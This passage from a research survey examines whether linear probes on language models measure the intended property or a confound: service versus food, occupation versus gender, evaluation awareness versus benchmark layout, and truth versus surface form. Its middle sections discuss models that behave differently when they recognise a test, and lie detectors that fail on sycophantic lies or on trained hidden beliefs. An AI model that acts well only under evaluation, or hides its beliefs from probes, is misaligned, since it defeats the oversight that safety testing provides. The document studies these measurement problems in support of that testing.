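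*CEBaB*, by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), includes this toy review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." An edit makes the lobster terrible and leaves the waiter rude. Suppose a probe for service scores the original 1 and the edited review −2, and its scores average 4 on reviews with good service and −1 on reviews with bad service. The confound shift is then $(1 - (-2))/(4 - (-1)) = 3/5 = 0.6$, which means that changing the lobster moved the service score by 60% of the gap between the averages for good and bad service.

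The measures can disagree, as they do for the artificial score $T + aN$ from the earlier argument about accuracy. These are the values at $\rho = 0.9$.

| Score | Decodability | Leakage | Reversed correlation | Confound shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $T + 0.01N$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| $T + 0.6N$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $T + 1.5N$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Leakage depends only on the order of the scores, so in this noiseless example a slight dependence on the confound produces as much leakage as a strong one. The reversed-correlation score drops only once the confound outweighs the intended property. It can also be misleading, because the score $-N$ does not include $T$ but still gets a perfect 1 on the reversed cases. Klein therefore calls it a stress test and not a measure of validity. Only the confound shift measures the size of the dependence, but it requires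 edited texts, while the other measures need only labels.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses worst-group accuracy, which is similar to the reversed-correlation score. It is a probe's accuracy on the combination of intended property and confound where the probe has the lowest accuracy, usually a rare combination in which the two conflict.

A researcher could apply the same ratio to similarity for an authorship representation, which has no single score for style. They would take two posts by one author, change only the topic of one, and divide the resulting drop in similarity by the average difference in similarity between same-author and different-author pairs.

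### The texts and the edits

Klein tested four combinations of intended property and confound.

| Intended property | Confound | Texts | Confound edits | Edits both judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | Restaurant reviews | 210 | 41% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Online biographies | 1,561 | 93% |
| Negative sentiment | Negation, such as "not" or "never" | Amazon reviews | 1,427 | 58% |
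| Negative sentiment | First-person wording, such as "I" or "my" | Amazon reviews | 1,083 | 68% |

Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite real restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different and everything else the same, and had five other workers label each version. The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of gender bias in classifying occupations. Klein used the language model gpt-oss-120b to swap the subject's first name, pronouns and gendered nouns in each biography. The same model edited the Amazon reviews by replacing short phrases. For instance, it changed "doesn't work" to "fails" and added "I" to "Received this book promptly".

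Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which one was edited or which attribute was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the intended property had stayed the same, with no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency. Both judges also had to find that the confound had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where a word list determined this and the judges checked that the opinion was equally strong.

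Any edit moves a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the intended property nor the confound. These edits moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap.

Klein fitted linear probes to two frozen language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, at seven layers each. Each layer had ten probes, fitted by three standard methods, the simplest of which takes the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. This gave 70 standard probes for each model and setting, each fitted on three different samples of 2,000 texts.

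### Equally accurate probes, different sensitivity

The next table covers the probes trained at $\rho = 0.9$ whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Intended property and confound | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes, out of 70 | Confound shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
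| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

With Qwen, rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the service score by more than half the class gap, even for the least sensitive of the nine equivalent probes. On the reversed cases, where food and service disagree, Qwen probes within 0.01 of the best had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69, so some did worse than chance.

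Choosing a more accurate probe doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity to confounds either. Among reasonably accurate Gemma probes, the more accurate ones tended to be less sensitive to food (rank correlation −0.61) but more sensitive to gender (+0.38).

A probe that responds fully to its intended property can also respond strongly to something else, so testing only the intended property can miss a bad probe. In Klein's test on the restaurant reviews, changing the service, which was the intended property, moved the score by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap for every probe close to the best. Changing the food moved it by −0.10 to 0.89 of the gap across models and training conditions.

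### Where the sensitivity comes from

First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive Amazon reviews (66% and 68%), whereas negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. Yet when Klein selected training reviews so that each confound had the same correlation with sentiment, the median shift was larger for first person (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06). The probes had learned the correlation in their training sample, whether or not it holds in reviews generally.

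Those figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. With uncorrelated training data, negation edits already moved the score slightly the other way, perhaps because changing "not good" to "bad" sharpens the opinion. Relative to that baseline, the correlation added 0.09 to 0.11 for negation and 0.11 to 0.16 for first person. By either measure, a confound can affect a probe without any natural link to the intended property. Kumar and colleagues had already shown this in an extreme case, using vectors that did not contain the probed attribute at all. The probe scored about 50% on uncorrelated data, and its score rose as the researchers strengthened the correlation between that attribute and one that the vectors did contain.

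Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the effect. For gender and both Amazon confounds, the average shift among the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero. For food, the average shift was 0.02 to 0.28 with Qwen. These probes also ranked the service correctly far more often when food and service disagreed, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90.

Individual reviews still show some sensitivity to food, but their shifts go in opposite directions and partly cancel in the average. With Qwen, the median probe had an average shift of 0.07 but an average absolute shift of 0.25. One reason for the remaining sensitivity is that the model represents food and service in similar ways. In its vectors, the direction that separates good service from bad has a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 with the direction that separates good food from bad among reviews with the same service (1 would mean the same direction).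 A change in food therefore also moves a review along the service direction, however well balanced the training data are. When Klein increased this overlap in a simulation with uncorrelated training data, the confound shift of standard probes grew by more than 0.8, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

### Choosing a better probe

Researchers usually try several layers and settings and keep the probe with the highest accuracy on development data, a separate set of texts used for such choices. Klein compared this with keeping the probe that has the highest reversed-correlation score, which requires labels for the confound but no edited texts. Klein also tried the second method with 35 extra probes from which the confound had been erased. Klein found the direction to erase by comparing texts with different values of the confound within each class of the intended property, so that the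 correlation between the confound and the property would not distort the direction. Each cell gives the confound shift for Qwen and then Gemma, after training at $\rho = 0.9$.

| Intended property and confound | Highest accuracy | Highest reversed-correlation score | Same, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
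| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

Average AUROC fell by at most 0.012 without the erased probes and 0.007 with them. These losses are small, but a service probe whose score still shifts by a third of the class gap when the food changes measures service poorly.

Balancing the training data seems to work better than erasure where it's possible. In one comparison on Qwen, a logistic regression probe for service had a shift of 0.83 after training on correlated data. Erasure reduced the shift to 0.34, balanced training to 0.13, and the two together to 0.02. But balancing needs many texts in which the confound and the intended property disagree, and these are scarce in strongly correlated data.

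In an appendix, Klein tests the method on a harder case, where the intended property is whether an online comment is toxic and the confound is whether it mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. After correlated training, the most accurate probes had reversed-correlation scores below 0.5, so they tended to rate harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. But the judges accepted only 13% of the edits that swapped one of these groups for Christians or straight people, and 29% of the reverse edits. Swapping the group in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple changes what the sentence claims, so there may be no edit that changes only the confound.

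### How far to trust the edits

The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately. Their kappa on the confound edits ran from 0.18 for negation to 0.55 for gender. One judge was simply much stricter than the other. Klein checked them in several ways:

- On 529 restaurant edits with human labels, 94% of the pairs that both judges accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the pairs. The price was that the judges also threw out half of the correct ones.
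- When Klein planted errors in accepted edits, at most 8% of reversed opinions got past both judges, and at most 18% of changes in the strength of an opinion. Small factual changes passed at least half the time, which the rules partly allow.
- Two other language models read a sample of accepted Amazon edits. They rated 2% to 14% of the first-person edits as wrong, and 12% to 22% of the negation edits.

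No person checked the biographies or the Amazon reviews. The results for first person and gender are probably reliable, because so few of the serious planted errors passed, but faulty edits could produce shifts about as large as the small ones for negation.

The restaurant results are the largest in the study, but they have a different weakness. The placebo edits swap only a few synonyms, which changes a review much less than rewriting its verdict on the food. The size of the edit probably doesn't explain much of the shift, because the same food edits produced an average shift close to zero in many of the probes trained on uncorrelated data. The exact figures depend on which edits are included. The shifts for Qwen's most accurate probes run from 0.46 to 0.89 with only the accepted human edits and from 0.61 to 1.15 with all of them, but the ranking of the probes hardly changes.

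A good result also covers only the confounds that someone thought to test. Campbell and Fiske made this point about psychological tests. If a measure of one trait overlaps little with measures of two others, a researcher still can't assume the same for the remaining traits. Similarly, a service probe that isn't sensitive to food might still respond to the length of the review or the price of the meal. There is also no agreed threshold for how much sensitivity is too much. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) raises the same objection to a related method from psychology, which checks whether a score predicts outcomes linked to the intended property better than outcomes linked to another property.

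### Matching the topic in training pairs

In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) dealt with topic when they built their probes and used paraphrases as the placebo. To flag risky questions sent to a hospital's AI assistant for cancer patients, they worked with oncologists to define three scales, each graded 0 to 2. Medical urgency runs from no urgent symptom to an emergency, and psychological urgency from no distress to suicidal intent. Topic sensitivity depends on the question's subject, from practical matters such as appointments to subjects such as prognosis and the end of life.

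A probe trained on ordinary graded questions could learn that liver metastases are urgent and parking isn't. To prevent this, the researchers took real low-grade searches from a Czech cancer centre's website and had a language model rewrite them as high-grade ones on the same topic. With $x_a$ for an original, $x_v$ for its rewrite and $n$ pairs, the direction of the probe is the average difference between their vectors:

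$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left(\text{emb}(x_v) - \text{emb}(x_a)\right)$$

Subtracting one vector from the other cancels whatever they share because of their topic. When a high-grade question had no such partner, the researchers mostly subtracted the average vector of the low-grade questions on its topic. A question's score is the dot product of its vector with $w$, after scaling $w$ to length 1.

On topic-matched pairs, changing the grade moved the probes' scores 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing did for medical urgency, and 6.2 times as much for psychological urgency. The scores moved in the expected direction in 94% to 99% of cases.

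The topic sensitivity scale grades the topic itself, so the researchers could not build topic-matched pairs for it. For 82% of the high-grade questions, they had to subtract the average of all low-grade questions, which were administrative. Changing the grade then moved the score only 1.9 times as much as paraphrasing did, and in the expected direction in 78% of cases. A question's topic accounted for 81% of the variation in its score, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency. Řeháček and colleagues conclude that this probe mainly separates clinical questions from administrative ones. Since scores on this scale should depend partly on topic, the 81% is weaker evidence against the probe than its small response to a change of grade.

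The ratios of 3.7 and 6.2 show that the urgency probes respond more to urgency than to wording. They don't show how the probes respond to a change of topic, since both kinds of edit keep the topic fixed. A score that added urgency and topic in equal parts would do just as well on this test, much as the service probes responded fully to service and often to food too. The 12% and 22% suggest that topic plays a modest part, but some topics really are more urgent than others, so those figures mix legitimate variation with any error. To separate the two, the researchers would need a third kind of edit that changes a question's topic but keeps it equally urgent.

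## Do probes for evaluation awareness and truth detect the concept or its usual surface form?

Safety tests of a language model are informative only if the model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from ordinary use, might behave well only when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a new model was misaligned because the model so often said it was in a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor check, because the question itself suggests a test. Researchers therefore train probes to read evaluation awareness from the model's internal vectors. Others train probes for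 truth, hoping to detect when a model says something it represents internally as false.

Researchers have no direct labels for evaluation awareness or truth. For evaluation awareness, they usually label prompts by origin, counting benchmark questions as tests and chat logs as ordinary use. But benchmark questions also tend to have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, while chat messages rarely do. For truth, researchers use lists of simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a probe could learn something specific to such statements.

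### Crossing context with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's context (whether it came from a test or a user) from its format (benchmark layout or free-form text), which gives four kinds of prompt.

| | From a test | From a user |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
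| Free-form text | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the messages, under instructions to preserve each user's request and not to mention a test. Devbunova left out messages that didn't suit any of the three benchmarks.

A probe could also have separated benchmark questions from ShareGPT messages by length, since their median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages for each bin. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind, with similar lengths.

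Devbunova then fitted linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at ten layers, training the standard probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24. The other layers gave similar results.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual opening lines | ShareGPT messages | ShareGPT messages in benchmark layout |
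|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications depend on the layout in every column. Formal language doesn't explain this, because when DeepSeek rewrote the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. Devbunova also found that some of the benchmark-style rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek had filled in. These answers had obscured part of the effect of layout, since removing them raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to about 95%.

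Devbunova counts the 94.5% as errors because the requests came from users. But a model can't see where a request came from, and few users type out a question with four lettered options. A person reading the rewritten version would probably take it for a test too, so perfect evaluation awareness might produce the same result. The 0% for MuTual is also ambiguous, because the first line of a conversation may contain no sign that it belongs to a test.

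The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the standard probe's output changes with layout and with nothing else Devbunova varied. So if the probe flags a new safety test as an evaluation, this may mean only that the test is laid out like a benchmark.

### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept once format no longer predicted the label. However, the training and held-out prompts came from the same sources, split 80 to 20. All the user prompts and none of the test prompts came from ShareGPT, so the probe could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogue, or DeepSeek's way of writing a multiple-choice question. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because length matching covered only the two kinds of prompt in the standard contrast.

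The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious. If an opening line carries no sign of a test, the model has no test to recognise, so a probe that classifies the line correctly may be detecting its source instead.

AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. In Devbunova's experiments, the paired probe classified none of their 920 prompts as evaluation. Devbunova takes this as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the probe hadn't learned to recognise tests regardless of format. If it had, it should have flagged at least some of these free-form prompts from unfamiliar sources, unless Llama itself doesn't recognise them as tests.

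A better check would keep whole sources out of the training data. It would also rewrite benchmark questions as casual messages, the reverse of what DeepSeek did, so that the free-form and formal test prompts had the same content.

### The earlier evidence that probes generalise

Nguyen and colleagues had reported the year before that their probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generalised to new datasets. Devbunova's criticism of the training data doesn't apply to their preferred probe. They trained it on pairs of identical questions, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated, with one copy answered "yes" and the other "no". The probe's direction is the average difference between the vectors at the answer. Both copies have the same layout, so layout can't have produced the difference.

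The weakness is that the test prompts and real requests in the data differ in wording. On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe detects meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations, but these comparisons rule out only length and special characters. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts from the same dataset and got an AUROC of 0.993. The dataset's test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, so words like "choices" indicate a test prompt, while words like "write" indicate a real request.

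Unlike the probe, the word-count classifier was trained on these labels, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But the classifier's 0.993 shows that surface form alone is enough to separate the prompts, so the probe's 0.816 is weak evidence that it detects anything beyond surface form.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied their probe to existing tests of deception. It classified all the prompts in a test about insider trading as evaluation, as well as 94% in one about deliberate underperformance and 81% in one about role-play. They suggest that these tests look artificial to the model. They also noticed that prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe's errors on real users' prompts included maths problems that resembled benchmark questions.

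### Rewriting prompts to look like ordinary use

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) used the same probe to make test prompts more realistic. They took 371 role-play scenarios and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each one seven times, turning its labelled sections into a single conversational paragraph. They kept the version the probe scored as most like ordinary use, or the original if no rewrite scored higher. The share of prompts above the probe's threshold for ordinary use rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Randomly altering sentences instead gave 15.1%.

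The researchers conclude that the gain came from targeted rewriting, not random variation. But they kept the best of seven targeted rewrites and did not select among the random edits in the same way. Even if rewriting only moved the score up or down at random, the best of seven versions would on average be about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. A fair control would also keep the best of seven random edits. The rewriting instructions also targeted layout, so even a real gain would fit Devbunova's explanation as well as it fits an increase in realism.

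Xiong and colleagues then gave both versions to six language models. Deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. They attribute the change to evaluation awareness, but their example suggests another explanation. In the original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a co-worker, and it must answer a colleague's question in character. In the rewrite, the employee asks the model for advice on what to say. This changes the task from telling a lie to helping someone else tell one, which could change the answers even if the model never considered whether it was being tested.

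### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël varied the wording that researchers use to build a probe, rather than the format of the test prompts. The usual method subtracts the average vector for prompts presented as ordinary use from the average for prompts presented as an evaluation. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, which gave 36 pairs, and placed them around identical task texts.

If a probe captured a model's evaluation awareness, the wording of the framings should matter little. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. The cosine was only 0.37 when the directions came from different pairs of framings.

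The choice of evaluation and ordinary-use wording determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being evaluated. Across the four Qwen2.5 models in Noël's study, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary-use wording could move it from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies had found correlations of opposite sign, both within this range.

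When Noël split the scoring prompts in half, each pair of framings gave much the same trend across the four models on both halves. The trends therefore reflect the framings and not just chance, although a correlation across four models is normally too noisy to interpret.

Noël measures the reliability of comparisons between models with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + E}, \qquad E = \frac{V_{\text{framing}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}$$

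Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to consistent differences between models, and $E$ is the error. Within the error, $V_{\text{framing}}$ is the variance due to different framings favouring different models, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the corresponding variance for scoring prompts, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains. $k$ is the number of framing pairs, and $n$ is the number of blocks of scoring prompts. With one pair of framings, as in current practice, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because they don't reduce the large framing term. Unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, which is still below the conventional target of 0.80.

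Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. This could be partly because the four models are about equally aware, in which case even a perfect probe would find little difference. When Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families, the coefficient reached at most 0.263.

As a further control, Noël took the training pairs from one of the earlier studies and randomly chose which prompt in each pair to label as the evaluation. The resulting directions were meaningless, but they still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. This happens because the usual score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across all layers, so it counts separation at any layer, regardless of which group of prompts scores higher. Even a meaningless direction will usually separate the prompts somewhat at one of the layers.

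The published correlation between model size and probe score held up better. Chaudhary and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.600 across 15 models, and correcting for the choice of the best layer reduced it only to 0.561, though Noël couldn't apply the stricter control to those models. Noël criticizes the method of measurement and doesn't settle whether models represent evaluation at all.

### Evidence for something beyond format

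Heidari and colleagues have some evidence that probes can detect evaluation awareness itself. They built probes for six models from only 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair matched in task and style, but one presented the model as talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers acknowledge that MASK and the chats also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the matched training pairs make it unlikely that surface features dominate the probe's direction. As with Nguyen and colleagues' probe, though, the matching controls for surface features in the training data but not in the test data.

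Their steering experiment is more informative. They shifted a model's vectors towards the evaluation end of the probe's direction as it generated text, and GPT-5.4 scored the text from 0 to 3 for how much awareness of a test it showed. The average score rose by about 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and by about 0.7 and 0.2 for two Olmo models. A direction that represented only layout would be unlikely to have this effect. But the probe's training prompts mention evaluators, so the direction might make a model write about evaluation without changing whether it treats its situation as a test. The probe's score also barely predicted which prompts led an unsteered model to mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them random directions did at least as well.

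Some models may recognise tests mainly by their format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts as test or ordinary use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. In the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, about 60% did, and most of the others involved the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not match its internal computation. But if a small model recognises tests by their format, a probe that responds to format could be measuring that model's evaluation awareness correctly.

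### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth probes are easier to test than evaluation-awareness probes, because researchers can change a statement's form and still know whether it is true. Negating the statement is a simple way to do this.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
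| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

On the first two statements, a probe that detects whether the city and country belong together gives the same answers as one that detects truth, but it gets both of the last two wrong.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested truth probes for LLaMA 30B, built with Azaria and Mitchell's earlier method. After training on other topics, the probes were about 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something correlated with truth in the training statements.

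Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, uses no truth labels. It makes two versions of each question, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions add up to 1, with one of them close to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can meet these conditions. For instance, a probe could assign 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version whenever a question mentions bees, and do the reverse whenever it doesn't.

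The problem also occurred in practice. A talk on this work, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes a dataset with a distracting character called Alice, who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes learned to detect Alice's view instead of the truth.

### Transfer to new kinds of statement

More recent work shows that the failure on negation depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle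 layers worked well on negated statements too.

The choice of layer can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used layers near the end of their model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this on models of increasing ability. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so a probe that does barely better than chance would qualify.

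Poulis and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a truth probe can ignore surface form. They trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and tested it on statements about cities, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". At layer 25, its average AUROC was 0.96. Sums and sentences about cities share almost no vocabulary or structure, so the probe must have detected something more general, presumably related to correctness.

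But a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to the statements about cities. In another test, the model had to count how many of five cities were in a given country. A probe trained on these counting statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, but a probe trained on statements about two cities reached only 0.57 on the counting statements. The vectors therefore contained information about whether the counting statements were true, but the two-city probe detected little of it. The researchers attribute this to the number of reasoning steps, although the counting statements were also longer.

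*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of statements on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these types transferred well to the others. But they failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user.

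A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But the result could have another explanation. Suppose, for example, that truth affects only the first of two numbers in a vector and sycophancy only the second.

| Text | Vector | Score from first number only | Sum of both numbers |
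|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False fact | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Honest answer to a user | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophantic answer | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

A probe trained on facts uses the first number and can't separate the last two texts. A probe trained on everything adds the two numbers and gets all four texts right, even though the model has no common signal for truth and honesty. That second probe would fail on a new kind of lie that affected only a third number. To rule this out, a researcher would have to leave one kind of lie out of the joint training and test the probe on it. The transfer among the five kinds of statement is better evidence of a shared signal, because each probe was trained on only one kind.

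Steering also provides little evidence that the model uses a general truth direction. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

Results for question answering are mixed too. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes generally fail to transfer to new tasks, although transfer is better between some pairs of tasks. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports good transfer across datasets with a different type of probe. Its probes transferred better when trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, than when trained on city locations. This suggests that varied training data make narrow cues less useful.

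### New wording for the same fact

A probe may also fail because the language model handles unfamiliar wording poorly. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by altering statements and training new probes on the altered text, instead of reusing probes trained on the original. They added typos, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, negated statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. On one set of simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before these changes. The lower the probability the model assigned to the new wording, the worse the probes did, and the same happened with other models and datasets.

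Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on how closely a statement resembles their training data. That dependence is a different problem from a probe learning the wrong feature. If a typo keeps a model from recognising the name of a city, even a perfect probe can't detect whether the model represents the statement as true. The decline also appeared on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, but the model may not have been able to answer them after the changes.

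### From false statements to lies

Most truth probes are trained on statements the model didn't write, but a lie detector has to work on what the model itself says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

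Cooney then tested both probes on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Both did much worse, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. Only a language model that read the step-by-step reasoning stayed accurate, averaging 82% across lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

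The prompts may have contained cues that made lying easier to detect, such as an explicit reason to lie. But training a model to lie may also change how it represents falsehood, so the drop doesn't show that the probes had relied on those cues. A researcher could test this by keeping the reason to lie in the prompt and comparing the same model's lies with its truthful answers.

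## Can a representation be trained to hold style without topic?

The tests so far check for a confound after training. Several groups have instead tried to keep topic out of style representations during training. How well this can work depends partly on whether style and content are separable.

### Words that belong to both

A representation can't keep all the evidence about an author without also keeping some content, because some word choices reflect both. For example, a beekeeper who writes "supersedure" where a beginner would write "the bees replaced their queen" reveals both a habit of expression and a subject. Similarly, "my wife" and "my husband" differ in meaning, but one of them may recur in a person's posts for years and help identify them.

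In *Style versus Content*, Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020) doubt that networks can learn to distinguish style from content. They trained several networks to reverse the sentiment of a text while preserving its content, without parallel texts to learn from. They found trade-offs between changing the style, preserving the content and writing fluently, which human judges confirmed. The researchers conclude that style cannot usefully be separated from content within these systems.

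Sentiment is an especially hard case, though. A review that calls the soup delicious and one that calls it awful make different claims, so no rewrite could reverse the sentiment and keep all the content. The result is much weaker evidence about stylistic choices such as "it's" or "it is", which don't change what a sentence claims.

Linguists also disagree about whether style can be separated from content. Wegmann and colleagues' survey describes a sociolinguistic criterion under which two wordings have the same referential meaning if they are true in exactly the same situations. By this criterion, "going" and "goin'" differ only in style, while "my wife" and "my husband" differ in meaning. But some linguists consider style and content intertwined, and the survey's working definition allows for some overlap.

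The survey gives the example of someone who talks more casually about American football than about ballroom dance. Removing everything that varies with topic would suit a researcher studying the person, who looks for what stays the same, but it would discard the changes that a researcher studying the situations looks for.

Removing topic also wouldn't guarantee that what remains is individual style. The survey found that several authorship representations group English exam essays by the writer's native language. It points out that training may never contrast two authors from the same social group, in which case a network can succeed by learning features of the group.

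### Why texts alone are not enough

Even if style and topic are distinct, a model may be unable to separate them using only texts. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for models trained without labels. A representation is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as topic, changes only one part of the vector.

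Suppose two independent numbers determine each text, a style $s$ and a topic $t$, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

$$u = \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad v = \frac{s-t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

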